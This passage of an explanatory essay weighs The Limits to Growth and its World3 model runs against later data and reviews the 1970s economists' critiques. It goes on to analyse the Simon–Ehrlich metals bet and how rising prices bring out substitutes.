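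A small example shows the effect. Suppose a world starts with 100 machines and 1,000 units of ore. Each decade, every machine that is not mining uses one unit of ore, builds one new machine and makes consumer goods. Half of all machines wear out each decade. The share of machines used for mining is taken from World3, extended in a straight line below 25 per cent. Output is the number of machines that are not mining.

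| Decade | Ore left at start (%) | Machines at start | Share used for mining (%) | Output | Output if mining costs rose from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 91 | 145 | 5 | 138 | 129 |
| 3 | 77 | 210 | 5 | 200 | 162 |
| 4 | 57 | 305 | 5 | 290 | 185 |
| 5 | 28 | 442 | 54 | 202 | 184 |
| 6 | 8 | 423 | 95 | 22 | 133 |
| 7 | 5 | 234 | 99 | 2 | 37 |

Output grows by 45 per cent a decade for four decades, while mining costs don't change. By the fifth decade there are 442 machines, but more than half are needed for mining. The rest cannot build enough to replace those that wear out, so output falls by 30 per cent that decade and by almost 90 per cent the next.

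The last column starts with the same amount of ore, but the share of machines needed for mining rises steadily from 5 per cent to 50 per cent as the first 70 per cent of the ore is used. Output levels off at about 185 for two decades before it declines. The ore still runs down, since nobody recycles it or finds a substitute, but the earlier signal of scarcity makes the peak lower and the fall less steep.

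### The main runs

In the standard run, people keep behaving much as they did between 1900 and 1970, and the world starts 1970 with enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. Industry grows until mining takes so much capital that investment can no longer replace worn-out factories. Farms then run short of fertiliser and fuel, and hospitals run short of equipment. Population keeps rising for some years after output peaks, and then hunger and poor health care push up the death rate. Turner reads the graph as showing that population falls by about half a billion per decade and average living standards return to those of the early twentieth century.

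Meadows and colleagues next doubled the resources in the model. In that run, industry grows for longer, and its pollution damages harvests and health until population falls. The effect on health depends on a guess about how pollution affects life expectancy, though the team reported that other plausible guesses didn't change the general pattern.

*The Limits to Growth* also includes runs with better technology. From 1975, industry in these runs recycles enough that each unit of output needs only a quarter as much new material, and it emits a quarter as much pollution per unit. Crop yields double, and no couple has an unwanted child. Even with all these changes combined, growth stops before 2100 because the soil erodes, resources run down and pollution rises again. Recycling and pollution control improve only once, so two doublings of industrial output cancel the fourfold savings.

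Collapse did not occur before 2100 when the team stopped both population and capital from growing and kept most of the technology. In the stabilised run, births equal deaths from 1975, and investment only replaces worn-out capital from 1990. Population levels off slightly above its 1970 size, with more than twice as much food per person and an average income about equal to Europe's at the time. In a more realistic version, couples choose to have two children, and population ends up much larger. If the same policies started in 2000 instead of 1975, the world would use about as much of its resources in those 25 years as it would otherwise have used between 1975 and 2100.

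The next table gives the approximate year each quantity peaks. The standard-run dates follow Turner's reading of the 1972 version of World3, and the doubled-resources dates are for a revised version that Meadows and colleagues published in 2004.

| Run | Industrial output per person | Food per person | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2015 | between 2015 and 2020 | 2030 |
| Doubled resources | early 2030s | before 2020 | 2040 |
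| Stabilised | levels off | levels off | levels off |

### What the book said about dates

The 1972 book contains no such list of years. Meadows and colleagues left the numbers off the vertical axes of their graphs, wrote that "the exact timing of these events is not meaningful", and repeated that none of the runs was a prediction.

*The Limits to Growth* is less cautious in its conclusions, which say that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years". "The most probable result" would be a sudden, uncontrollable decline in population and industry. Under the IPCC's test, calling this result the most probable makes the claim a conditional forecast, with a deadline of 2072. The forecast does not include the years in which the model's curves peak.

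The book set an earlier deadline for farmland. Meadows and colleagues expected a "desperate land shortage" before 2000 if population kept growing at the same rate and each person still needed 0.4 hectares. But population growth slowed, and the world now uses about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. They had also noted that each doubling of yields would postpone the shortage by about 30 years.

### The table of years until minerals run out

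Many people believe the book predicted that the world would run out of oil, copper and other minerals by about 1990. Turner finds this claim in a 1972 review by three economists in the *New York Times*. Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) notes that even the United Nations Environment Programme later repeated it.

The likely source is a table of 19 minerals and fuels. For each one, the table lists how many years known reserves would last at the current rate of use, and how many they would last if use kept growing. The second figure comes from a short formula. If the world uses C tonnes a year now and use grows at a rate r, total use after T years is

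C × (e^(rT) − 1) / r

Reserves that would last s years at the current rate amount to s × C tonnes. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives

T = ln(rs + 1) / r

For copper, s, the number of years reserves would last at constant use, was 36, and r, the yearly growth in use, was 4.6 per cent, or 0.046. Then rs + 1 is 2.656, its natural logarithm is 0.977, and dividing by 0.046 gives 21 years. With five times the reserves, s is 180 and the copper lasts 48 years, only a little more than twice as long, because use keeps growing.

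The formula also shows why doubling the resources in World3 changed so little. At 4 per cent growth, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76.

Meadows and colleagues used the table to illustrate what growth does to a fixed stock, and warned immediately afterwards that actual supplies would depend on much more complicated factors. The formula gives chromium a lifetime of 95 years, but they got 125 when they allowed for rising costs, better mining and substitutes. Their standard run assumed a 250-year supply of resources rather than the table's short lifetimes.

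*The Limits to Growth* did invite the misreading, though. It said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" if use kept growing at 4.6 per cent a year, and a hurried reader could easily overlook the condition. Copper use grew more slowly than that. Known reserves also increased, because they include only ore that companies have found and can mine profitably at current prices.

### Comparisons with later data

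Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, compared three of the original runs with data from 1970 to 2000 on population, birth and death rates, food, services, industrial output, resources and pollution. For quantities that nobody measures directly, he used substitutes, such as carbon dioxide concentration for pollution. The data matched the standard run well but the technology and stabilised runs poorly.

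This result is less impressive than it sounds because the other two runs assume sweeping changes from 1975 that no government made, so they were bound to differ from the data. Turner did not test the run with doubled resources, which stays close to the standard run until mining costs rise. His comparison could therefore show that the world had not adopted the book's policies, but not whether it was heading for a mineral shortage.

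In 2014 Turner extended the data to 2010, although his figures for industrial output stopped in 2007. He again preferred the standard run and concluded that collapse might be imminent, starting with a sharp fall in industrial output per person around 2015. He also suggested that the 2008 financial crisis might be an early sign of it. His evidence on resources was ambiguous, because his lower estimate of the world's fossil fuels fitted the standard run and his higher one fitted the technology run.

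Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, called Turner's date "a pretty big call", and the date turned out to be wrong. The pandemic reduced world industrial output per person in 2020, but output soon recovered and is now above its 2015 level. The pandemic also raised the death rate in 2020 and 2021, after which the rate fell back.

Herrington tested the 2004 version of World3 against data available in 2019, adding the doubled-resources run and two more variables. She counted a run as matching a variable if its value was within about 20 per cent of the actual value and its recent rate of change was within about 50 per cent of the actual rate. Including ties, the technology run came closest for seven variables, doubled resources for six, the standard run for four and the stabilised run for three. For two variables, no run matched.

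Her figures also show that the runs differed little by then. This table gives the percentage by which each run was above or below the actual value at the latest date she tested. Industrial output has ranges because she used more than one measure of it.

| Quantity | Standard | Doubled resources | Technology | Stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
| Food per person | −15 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
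| Industrial output per person | +1 to +7 | +3 to +9 | +3 to +9 | +12 to +19 |
| Human welfare | −4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

For population, the best and worst runs are six percentage points apart, well inside the 20 per cent margin Herrington allowed. The standard run and the doubled-resources run are at most two points apart on any measure. She acknowledges that several of the runs do not diverge much until 2020 and that a few more years of data could change her ranking.

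The rates of change are more informative, and match the model less well. In the last five years she tested, food per person fell in all four runs but rose in reality. In the standard run, it fell more than twice as fast as it actually rose. Human welfare, a combined index of income, education and life expectancy, had also started to fall in the standard run but not in reality.

### Why forty years of agreement settles so little

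If the world in the earlier example of machines and ore had started with 2,000 units of ore instead of 1,000, output in the first four decades would have been the same, at 95, 138, 200 and 290. In the fifth decade it would have been 420 instead of 202. Someone who checked the example against forty years of perfect data would therefore have learned nothing about how much ore there was, which determines when the decline begins.

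World3 has more links than this, so data from the growth phase can provide some test of it. The team was right that population and industry would keep growing for decades and that birth rates would fall. But extending each 1970 trend, with a gradual slowdown, would have predicted much of this too. We can credit World3's account of collapse only if the data match the model on something that simple extrapolation would miss, above all a downturn.

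Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, instead adjusted the model to better fit data for 1995 to 2012. According to Herrington, they found that the world had invested more in pollution control, food production and services than it does in the doubled-resources run.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, tuned 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight series of data, mostly covering the past 50 years. Starting from the doubled-resources run, a program varied one parameter at a time, kept the value that gave the smallest total error, and repeated this until the error stopped shrinking. The final error was 18 per cent lower than the standard run's. The adjusted model has about 30 per cent more resources than the standard run but still collapses for lack of them between 2024 and 2030. Pollution peaks about 50 years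 later than in the standard run.

Some of the adjusted values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75 to 102 per cent, which is impossible, and the delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to 116. The adjusted model also fits the data on food, resources and human welfare worse than the standard run does. A program that can alter 35 numbers may reduce the total error with values that make no sense individually, in which case the date of the collapse deserves little confidence. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak, because resources and pollution, the two possible causes, are the hardest quantities to compare with data.

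The blog post *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* presents a newer calculation by Berndt Warm, in which industrial and food production peak at about the present and population begins to decline around 2030. Like the 2023 recalibration, it places the decisive change just after the data end.

### A verdict, and how the next twenty years could change it

The book's main forecast is *unresolved*, because its deadline is 2072. Meadows and colleagues did not make the prediction for 1990 or 2000 that some critics count as failed. Turner's dated version, in which industrial output per person falls sharply from about 2015, has *failed*. The standard run was never a forecast of particular years, but if we treat it as one, it is already about a decade too early on output and food. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful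 than the standard run assumed. He thought pollution, especially greenhouse gases, would stop growth instead.

It could also be unclear in 2072 whether the main forecast was right, because it applies only if growth continues unchanged, and the population growth rate has already fallen by more than half from its peak. The standard run is easier to test. In that run, the population in the mid-2040s is about 800 million below its peak, whereas the United Nations expects the actual population to still be growing then.

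| Observation by the mid-2040s | For the standard run | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output per person | Falls for a decade or more without a great war or pandemic | Keeps rising |
| Share of investment going to mines and wells | Rises from a few per cent to a quarter or more | Stays at a few per cent |
| Food per person | Falls worldwide | Holds steady or rises |
| Death rates at each age | Rise in most regions | Keep falling |
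| World population | Shrinks because more people die | Grows, or shrinks because fewer are born |

Death rates have to be compared at each age because the world's population is getting older. Deaths per thousand people will probably rise over these decades even if everyone's health improves, and a graph of that figure alone would seem to confirm the standard run. An early peak in population would not confirm the standard run if small families caused it, as in Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's forecast for 2056.

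The most direct test of the standard run is the share of investment going to extraction, because a rise in that share causes the run's collapse. If heat and drought reduced harvests while metals and fuels stayed cheap, that would support the doubled-resources run instead.

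## What economists and modellers said against the models in the 1970s

Experts objected to *The Limits to Growth* as soon as it appeared, although lists of failed predictions present it as a case of experts getting the future wrong. Within two years, economists, engineers and policy researchers had attacked nearly every part of World3. They also attacked World2, its simpler forerunner, which Forrester described in *World Dynamics* (1971).

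Cole, Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex wrote the longest critique, *Thinking about the future*, better known by its American title, *Models of Doom* (1973). American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* calls it the most carefully argued rebuttal. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, wrote the harshest critique, a December 1973 article on World2 titled *Measurement without Data*.

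### The dispute over births

Nordhaus counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships in World2 and wrote that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data". His main example was population. He said in an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans 1974) that Forrester had assumed population grows faster as people become richer, although almost every study had found the opposite.

The equations, which Cultural Evolution Society's *Model 8* reproduces, allow a check. World2 starts from 40 births and 28 deaths a year per thousand people and multiplies each by factors for food, crowding, pollution and the material standard of living. The factors are all about 1 at 1970 conditions. If only the material standard changes, the results are:

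| Material standard (1970 = 1) | Births per thousand | Deaths per thousand | Population growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 50 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 40 | 28 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 34 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 28 | 14 | 1.4 |

In Forrester's model, births fall as people grow richer, but deaths fall too, so a rich world's population grows slightly faster than the world's did in 1970. Nordhaus plotted this assumption beside figures for real countries, and the two looked nothing alike.

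Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had taken one relationship out of the model and compared it with data from countries where food and everything else had changed as well. When they ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, roughly as in the data. The equations support this. With World2's starting values for 1900, the birth rate is 49 per thousand, compared with about 40 in 1970.

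But Nordhaus was right about what happens when World2 becomes rich. However prosperous it gets, births stay at 28 per thousand or more unless hunger, crowding or pollution reduces them. Sweden's rate had fallen to half that by the 1930s. Doubling the food supply in World2 also raises births by 60 per cent. Forrester had therefore left out the later part of the demographic transition, which demographers already knew well.

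Nordhaus was wrong to extend the complaint to World3, where higher incomes make parents want fewer children. He also exaggerated the effect of the correction. He told Oltmans that slower population growth made the results "absolutely different", with more affluence than the world had ever seen, but he had tested this on a simplified version of World2. When the Cultural Evolution Society halved the normal birth rate in the full World2, living standards rose sharply at first, but then pollution did too, and apparently brought down both living standards and population.

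### Technical progress as an assumption

Nordhaus's second objection was that World2 assumed no technological progress. Economists had estimated that the output from a given quantity of labour, capital, land and resources had risen by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year over the previous century, but Forrester set this rate at zero.

In a later article, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, showed how much depends on that choice. He used a standard growth model in which land is fixed, resource use shrinks each year and capital grows in step with output. Income per person then grows at the rate

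g = [h − (1 − a − b) × n − c × m] / (1 − b)

where h is the rate of technical progress, n is population growth, m is the yearly decline in resource use, and a, b and c measure how strongly output depends on labour, capital and resources. Nordhaus set a at 0.6, b at 0.2, c at 0.1, n at 1 per cent and m at 0.5 per cent. Without technical progress, income per person falls by 0.3 per cent a year and is about a quarter lower after a century. With progress of 1 per cent a year, it ends the century about two and a half times higher. The break-even rate is only 0.25 per cent.

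Cole and colleagues at Sussex tested the same point on the world models. Meadows and colleagues had allowed a single improvement in resource supply and pollution control. The Sussex group let both improve by a small percentage every year, which postponed the collapse indefinitely.

The formula for mineral lifetimes in *The Limits to Growth* helps to explain why. At 4 per cent growth in use, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years. If industry needs 2 per cent less material per unit of output each year, use grows at only 2 per cent and the supply lasts 90 years. If it needs 4 per cent less, the supply lasts the full 250 years. If it needs 5 per cent less, use shrinks by 1 per cent a year, so total use never exceeds 100 years' worth at the starting rate and the supply never runs out.

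The Meadows group replied that endless exponential improvement was itself an assumption, and that new technology costs money and takes time to spread. This is a serious answer, because improving by 2 per cent a year for two centuries means making each unit of output with about a fiftieth of the material, and past progress can't guarantee that. But constant technology was also an assumption, and a century of evidence contradicted it. The Meadows group bore more of the burden of proof because it had called collapse the most probable result of continued growth.

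In a short note in *Science* in 1972, Robert Boyd added technology to World2 as a technological optimist would, and the model produced prosperity. Optimists and their opponents could each get the answer they expected by entering their own beliefs, so the model could not settle the argument between them. Allen (1975) examined two modified versions of the world model in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a RAND Corporation paper, and concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the model's value for making policy.

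### Missing prices

Nordhaus complained that people in World2 use up their resources like lemmings going over a cliff. Prices don't rise, and firms don't economise or recycle. In a market, mine owners who expect a shortage have a reason to hold some ore back, which raises the price before the best deposits are gone and gives buyers time to adjust. World3 has no such early price rise, which makes its collapse more violent.

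The Meadows group later replied that they had left prices out because the model already moved capital to wherever shortages appeared, as prices would. This accounts for how mining companies respond once costs rise, but not for the search for substitutes while costs are still low. Most of the evidence on how well prices encourage that search comes from later decades.

Three other economists raised further objections. Carl Kaysen, reviewing the book in *Foreign Affairs* in 1972, objected to measuring resources as a fixed physical stock. He argued that investment creates usable land by draining swamps and irrigating deserts, and usable minerals by paying for exploration, so the limits can grow. Robert Solow, who taught at MIT like the modellers, asked why output per ton of a natural resource should not rise steadily, as output per worker had. Wilfred Beckerman argued that factories pollute too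 much because they can use air and water for free, and that a pollution tax would correct this without halting growth.

Beckerman's remedy, pollution taxes, works only if governments adopt it. Nordhaus conceded in 1992 that legislators had resisted such taxes and had instead passed badly designed rules.

### The Sussex group's two other tests

Most of *Models of Doom* examines the models sector by sector, with chapters on minerals, population, farming, capital and pollution. The pollution chapter objects that a single total for all long-lived pollutants has little meaning, since they harm different things in different places. The farming chapter argues that politics and poverty limited food production more than the physical supply of land did. Christopher Freeman called his opening chapter "Malthus with a computer" because he thought the modellers had reached Malthus's conclusions by starting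 from his assumptions.

The group also ran the model backwards from 1900 to see whether it would reproduce the nineteenth century. It did not, and the population soon took on values that history rules out. This failure proves little, because small errors grow when a model of this kind runs in reverse. In World2, for instance, a nearly clean environment absorbs pollution in about 0.6 years. An error in the starting level of pollution therefore fades within a few years when the model runs forwards, but multiplies by about five every year when it runs backwards. At that rate, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself in under nine years. Starting the model in 1850 and running it forwards would have been a fairer test.

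### Small changes in World3's numbers

P. J. Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh published a more informative test in 1976. They found that World3's population did not collapse if they changed three parameters by 10 per cent each, starting in 1975: the capital needed to produce a unit of output, the lifetime of that capital, and the share of output that people consume.

A rough calculation shows why such small changes matter. Three units of industrial capital in World3 produce about one unit of output a year, capital lasts 14 years, and people consume 43 per cent of output. Suppose that 35 per cent of output goes into new industrial capital and that mining uses 5 per cent of the capital. New investment then adds 11.1 per cent to the capital stock each year, wear removes 7.1 per cent, and industry grows by 3.9 per cent. If each parameter changes by 10 per cent in the direction that slows growth,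 investment adds 8.8 per cent and wear removes 7.9 per cent. Growth drops to 0.9 per cent, and industry's doubling time rises from 18 years to 77.

Nobody knew these worldwide averages to within 10 per cent in 1972. If an error of that size decides whether billions of people die early, the model can't show that collapse is probable, even though a defender can say that the result confirms the book's message, since the book recommended slower industrial growth.

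Nordhaus (1975), in *World Modelling from the Bottom Up*, reported that speakers at a conference the previous October had called World3 a poor model because its predictions were so unstable. He disagreed with that reasoning because nothing guarantees that human affairs are stable. He wanted modellers to attach probabilities to their results by estimating how uncertain each parameter is, working out how that uncertainty affects the results, and publishing the range of outcomes. This would have been prohibitively expensive in 1975 for models with hundreds or thousands of parameters, and he concluded that such models were too big to evaluate. He also questioned the common practice of assuming no technical progress as a cautious worst case, because a worst case is of little use to planners unless they know how likely it is.

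### What survived in 1992

Nordhaus returned to the subject when three of the original team published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, in 1992. The sequel changed a few numbers and allowed spending on pollution control, but it still left out continuing technical progress. In its baseline run, food per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40 per cent over the next thirty years, whereas actual food per person rose.

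Nordhaus kept his objections about technology, substitution and excessive complexity. He also complained that the modellers had invented their own definitions instead of using those of national accounts. The sequel recommended an industrial output of $350 per person, which it equated with European comfort, and he pointed out that Portugal's income per person was then almost $8,000. Dennis Meadows told him the $350 meant consumer goods at 1968 prices. Nordhaus calculated that the figure was too low by a factor of 11 even on that reading.

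Nordhaus had dropped the charge of "measurement without data". He now wrote that the modellers had made some attempt to match equations such as the one for population to the available figures, and he praised their documentation. Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), in which the chemist Ugo Bardi defends the modellers, treats this as a retreat. Bardi has a point, though matching a few curves to past data is much weaker than estimating each relationship and its margin of error.

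Nordhaus conceded that the pessimistic outcome was possible. He assumed in his own growth equation that capital and labour can always replace resources, however scarce. But if production needs some minimum amount of a resource and technology can't reduce that minimum, output must eventually fall as the resource runs down, even in a perfect market. "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it," he wrote. The dispute was therefore about measurable facts, such as how easily one input replaces another.

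Nordhaus estimated from studies of separate sectors that scarcity would slow world growth by 0.31 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2050. More expensive energy accounted for half of that, and greenhouse warming for only 0.03 points. Income per person would still grow by about 1.3 per cent a year. Martin Weitzman, an economist who commented on the paper, found this reasonable but was less sure of it than Nordhaus. Weitzman warned that spending on pollution control could understate the cost of pollution by a factor of two or three.

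Economists found pollution the hardest part of the modellers' case to dismiss. Nordhaus considered a pollutant that accumulates, fades slowly and causes a catastrophe above some level. If emissions per unit of output can't fall, that level sets a ceiling on output. He used carbon dioxide as an example and supposed that doubling its concentration would be catastrophic. About two-thirds of emissions stayed in the air, for 120 years on average, and a doubling meant an extra 600 billion tonnes of carbon. The highest sustainable rate of emissions was therefore 600 / 120 / (2/3), or 7.5 billion tonnes a year. The world emitted 6 billion when he wrote and emits more than 10 billion from fossil fuels now. He stressed that nobody had shown the assumptions to be realistic, and the ratio of emissions to output has since fallen a good deal. But his example follows the same logic as World3's pollution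 crisis, and market prices alone would not prevent such a crisis.

### How experts divided

Economists were the most hostile group, but not the first. According to Sommer (1982), in *The Future of System Dynamics*, operations researchers had already criticised system dynamics, Forrester's method of modelling with stocks and feedback loops. Economists joined them when Forrester applied the method to cities and then to the world. Not all economists were hostile. Oltmans contrasted the American critics with the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, a Nobel laureate who was studying the same global trends in Rotterdam.

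Researchers at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina objected instead that the modellers worried about a future catastrophe while most of humanity was already living through one. The researchers built their own model to estimate how soon every region could meet its people's basic needs. Nordhaus found many technical faults in it but thought it was a significant improvement on World3.

Weitzman tried to explain why intelligent people looking at the same world reached such different conclusions. An ecologist who studies algae, anchovies or arctic foxes finds that every population meets a limit, and expects the same of humans. An economist studies two centuries in which people overcame one apparent limit after another. In forecasting terms, ecologists and economists chose different reference classes. Weitzman also noted that leading nineteenth-century economists had expected growth to stop, and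 wondered whether economists might change their minds again.

Values and loyalties also shaped the dispute. *The World Model Controversy* (Myrtveit, 2005) classified it as a disagreement over facts, theories, principles and values. The Meadows group made a similar point to its Sussex critics, contrasting a view of humans as masters of nature with one of humans as a species that depends on it. Both sides were sometimes careless. Robert Stavins, the other economist who commented on Nordhaus's 1992 paper, mistook the book's table of mineral lifetimes for a forecast and said that by its estimates the world should already have run out of gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead. Bardi wrote in his 2018 introduction that the journal that printed Nordhaus's attack had refused Forrester's reply, but according to the book extract that follows, there is no record that Forrester ever submitted it there.

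### Could a reader in 1973 have known?

By the end of 1973, a careful reader had enough evidence to reject the claim that collapse was the most probable result of continued growth. Published research showed that births fall in rich countries and that productivity had risen for a century. Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse had reported in 1963 that the real cost of extracting minerals had been falling for decades. Boyd and the Sussex group had shown that plausible changes to the models' assumptions reversed the result. Within a few years, the results of published world models varied even more widely. *Understanding World Models* reports that they ranged from mass starvation to universal prosperity for two or three times the population of the day.

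It was much harder to know that the optimists were right. Nordhaus said he had concentrated on World2 because the equations of World3 were not yet generally available. His article appeared during the Arab oil embargo, shortly before oil reached four times its price of a few months earlier, so a reader could easily have thought that events were proving him wrong. He told Oltmans that natural gas was extremely scarce and that the world would not run out of energy if nuclear fusion became available. Gas turned out to be plentiful, and fusion still supplies no commercial power.

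The two sides' views on pollution were compatible. Nordhaus said in the same interview that the price system could not be expected to provide clean air and water and had so far failed to protect the atmosphere.

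## The Simon–Ehrlich bet and how prices bring out substitutes

Critics of World3 argued that rising prices would make people look for substitutes long before a material ran out. In 1980 Julian Simon, then an economist at the University of Illinois, offered to bet on a version of this claim. He would stake $10,000 that raw materials not controlled by governments, including grain and oil, would not cost more "in the long run". Whoever accepted could choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, accepted for $1,000 and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

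### The terms and the payment

On paper, Ehrlich's side bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later, the two sides would value the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. If the metals were worth more than the original $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if they were worth less, Ehrlich's side would pay. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats this as a short sale by Simon, which profits if prices fall. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

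In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. He enclosed a sheet of metal prices but no note, according to *The Bet* (Weeks, 2014).

The metals did not lose 58 per cent of their value, as their individual prices show. Many people think they did because the $576 payment is 58 per cent of $1,000, and Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains the payment this way.

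| Metal | Price in 1980 | Price in 1990 | Change in dollars (%) | Change after inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (per pound) | $3.90 | $3.70 | −5 | −40 |
| Copper (per pound) | $1.01 | $1.23 | +22 | −23 |
| Nickel (per pound) | $2.96 | $4.02 | +36 | −14 |
| Tin (per pound) | $8.72 | $3.88 | −56 | −72 |
| Tungsten (per 20 pounds of oxide) | $130 | $61 | −53 | −70 |

After inflation, prices fell by an average of 44 per cent. Even if tin and tungsten had been free by 1990, the average fall would have been only 55 per cent.

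The $576 payment makes sense if Ehrlich calculated it in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices rose by about 58 per cent over the decade, so $1,000 in 1980 was equivalent to about $1,585 in 1990. On that basis, the metals cost about $1,009 in 1990, a real fall of 576 / 1,585, or 36 per cent. Before adjusting for inflation, the basket cost almost the same as in 1980. The table shows a larger fall partly because its figures for copper, nickel and tungsten are annual averages, while the bet used September prices.

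Other accounts contain smaller errors. Public Radio Tulsa says prices fell by an average of 50 per cent, which is somewhat too high. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) says all five metals became cheaper even before adjusting for inflation, but copper rose from 101 to 123 cents a pound, according to *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010*, a US Geological Survey compilation.

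### Why each metal became cheaper

The price of tin fell furthest, largely because the International Tin Council, a cartel of producing and consuming countries, collapsed. The council had supported the price since 1956 by buying tin whenever it was cheap. High prices encouraged new mines, especially in Brazil, and led food companies to switch to aluminium and plastic packaging. The council borrowed heavily to keep buying until it reached its credit limit in late 1985. It then stopped, and the price fell by about half within months. A US State Department expert told The Christian Science Monitor in October 1990 that demand had dropped throughout the previous ten years while production had risen (*World Tin Producers Battle Glut*).

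Simon had offered to bet only on materials that governments did not control, so tin arguably should not have been in the basket. He would have won without it, since the other four metals fell by an average of 37 per cent.

Tungsten became cheaper mainly because China sold more of it. Shedd's *Tungsten* describes how the 1981–82 recession cut demand as Chinese exports were growing. The price kept falling in the late 1980s even though Western industry was using plenty of tungsten. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* also credits the collapse of the Soviet Union, but Russian tungsten began reaching the world market in 1992, after the bet ended.

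Copper producers had expanded in the late 1970s and were near peak output when the recession began. The resulting glut lasted five years and at first shut down about a third of American mine production. The surviving companies cut their costs. The Adam Smith Institute emphasises a newer process that dissolves copper out of oxide ores, which miners had found hard to use. A mine in Arizona was using this process by 1968, although the Institute dates the first plant to 1982. Companies adopted it more widely in the 1980s.

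Nickel and chromium are used mainly in stainless steel, and both were expensive shortly before the bet ended. Nickel producers had closed capacity when prices were low, and then demand for stainless steel jumped. The monthly price of nickel rose from $1.60 a pound in early 1987 to $8.17 in April 1988, before new production, scrap and Soviet exports brought it down. Our World in Data finds that both metals were more expensive in 1989 than in 1980. Simon would still have won if the bet had ended in 1989, because tin and tungsten prices had fallen so far that the basket was nearly a fifth cheaper than in 1980, based on annual prices.

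New supplies and substitutes did lower prices, as Simon expected, but so did a recession, a bankrupt cartel and China's trade policy. The Adam Smith Institute replies that Simon was really betting that such events happen regularly. That defence is reasonable, but a decade's prices can't test it, because wars, strikes and booms, which can raise prices, also happen regularly. Papp, Corathers and colleagues (2007), in *Chromium (Cr), copper (Cu), manganese (Mn), molybdenum (Mo), nickel (Ni), and steel*, found that major events such as wars, recessions and China's growth were the main influences on the prices of the metals they studied.

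### Reruns of the bet

The starting date helped Simon. Sabin (2013) notes in *Betting the Future of the Planet* that 1980 followed a decade of mostly rising metal prices. The same basket bought in 1970 would have gained about 30 per cent after inflation by 1980, mostly because of tin.

Kiel and colleagues worked out who would have won the bet in every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, and concluded that Simon was lucky. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. He would also have won 59.5 per cent of the 84 periods of 25 years. The actual bet covered one of the 15 worst decades for Ehrlich, and his best was the one ending in 2008.

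This result is weaker than it looks because the 99 periods overlap. A single boom can determine the outcome of ten of them, and the data contain only about ten separate decades. A fair coin gives at least six heads in ten tosses 38 per cent of the time.

The terms of the bet also favoured Ehrlich. A metal that doubles in price adds $200 to the basket, while one that halves takes away only $100. Suppose each of the five metals is equally likely to double or halve, independently of the others. The basket then gains value if at least two double, which happens in 26 of the 32 combinations, or 81 per cent. Metal prices tend to rise and fall together, so the advantage is smaller in practice, but Ehrlich could still expect to win most such bets even if metals were not becoming scarcer.

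Our World in Data avoids this problem by scoring each metal separately, decade by decade, and finds that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the time. Since 1900, the real prices of the five metals have fluctuated without much overall change, while world production has grown 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. The article also cites research that found no clear trend in mineral prices since 1840. But Wellmer and Kürsten (1992) found that copper had become cheaper between 1900 and about 1990.

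Prices since then only partly support Ehrlich. After inflation, copper averaged about 14 per cent more in 2025 than in 1980, at roughly $4.50 a pound, but nickel was about 40 per cent cheaper and tin cost around half as much. In January 2026 copper passed $13,000 a tonne, nearly 50 per cent above its 1980 price in real terms. Tungsten rose above its 1980 level in 2025, after China restricted exports.

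Simon was therefore lucky to win by so much, and in some decades he would have lost. He lost a later bet on timber prices and paid up early. But he had said that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, which has been roughly true of these metals for more than a century. Ehrlich's forecast counts as *failed* because he expected scarcity to raise prices by 1990, and they fell for reasons other than his warning.

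### From shortage to substitute

When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and the higher price can correct the shortage. Users waste less of the material. Mining companies explore for more and start to work poorer ores, which are now worth the expense. Scrap dealers recover more, manufacturers switch to other materials, and researchers look for ways to do without the costly one. Some of these responses take weeks and others take decades.

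Cobalt went through the whole sequence within a few years. In the 1970s most of it came from Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as a by-product of copper mining. When rebels invaded Zaire's mining region in 1978, demand was rising, stocks were low, and the US government had stopped selling cobalt from its stockpile. The average price rose from $5.62 a pound in 1977 to $32.83 in 1979. Yet Zaire produced more cobalt in 1978 than in 1977, so the price rose largely because buyers feared a shortage.

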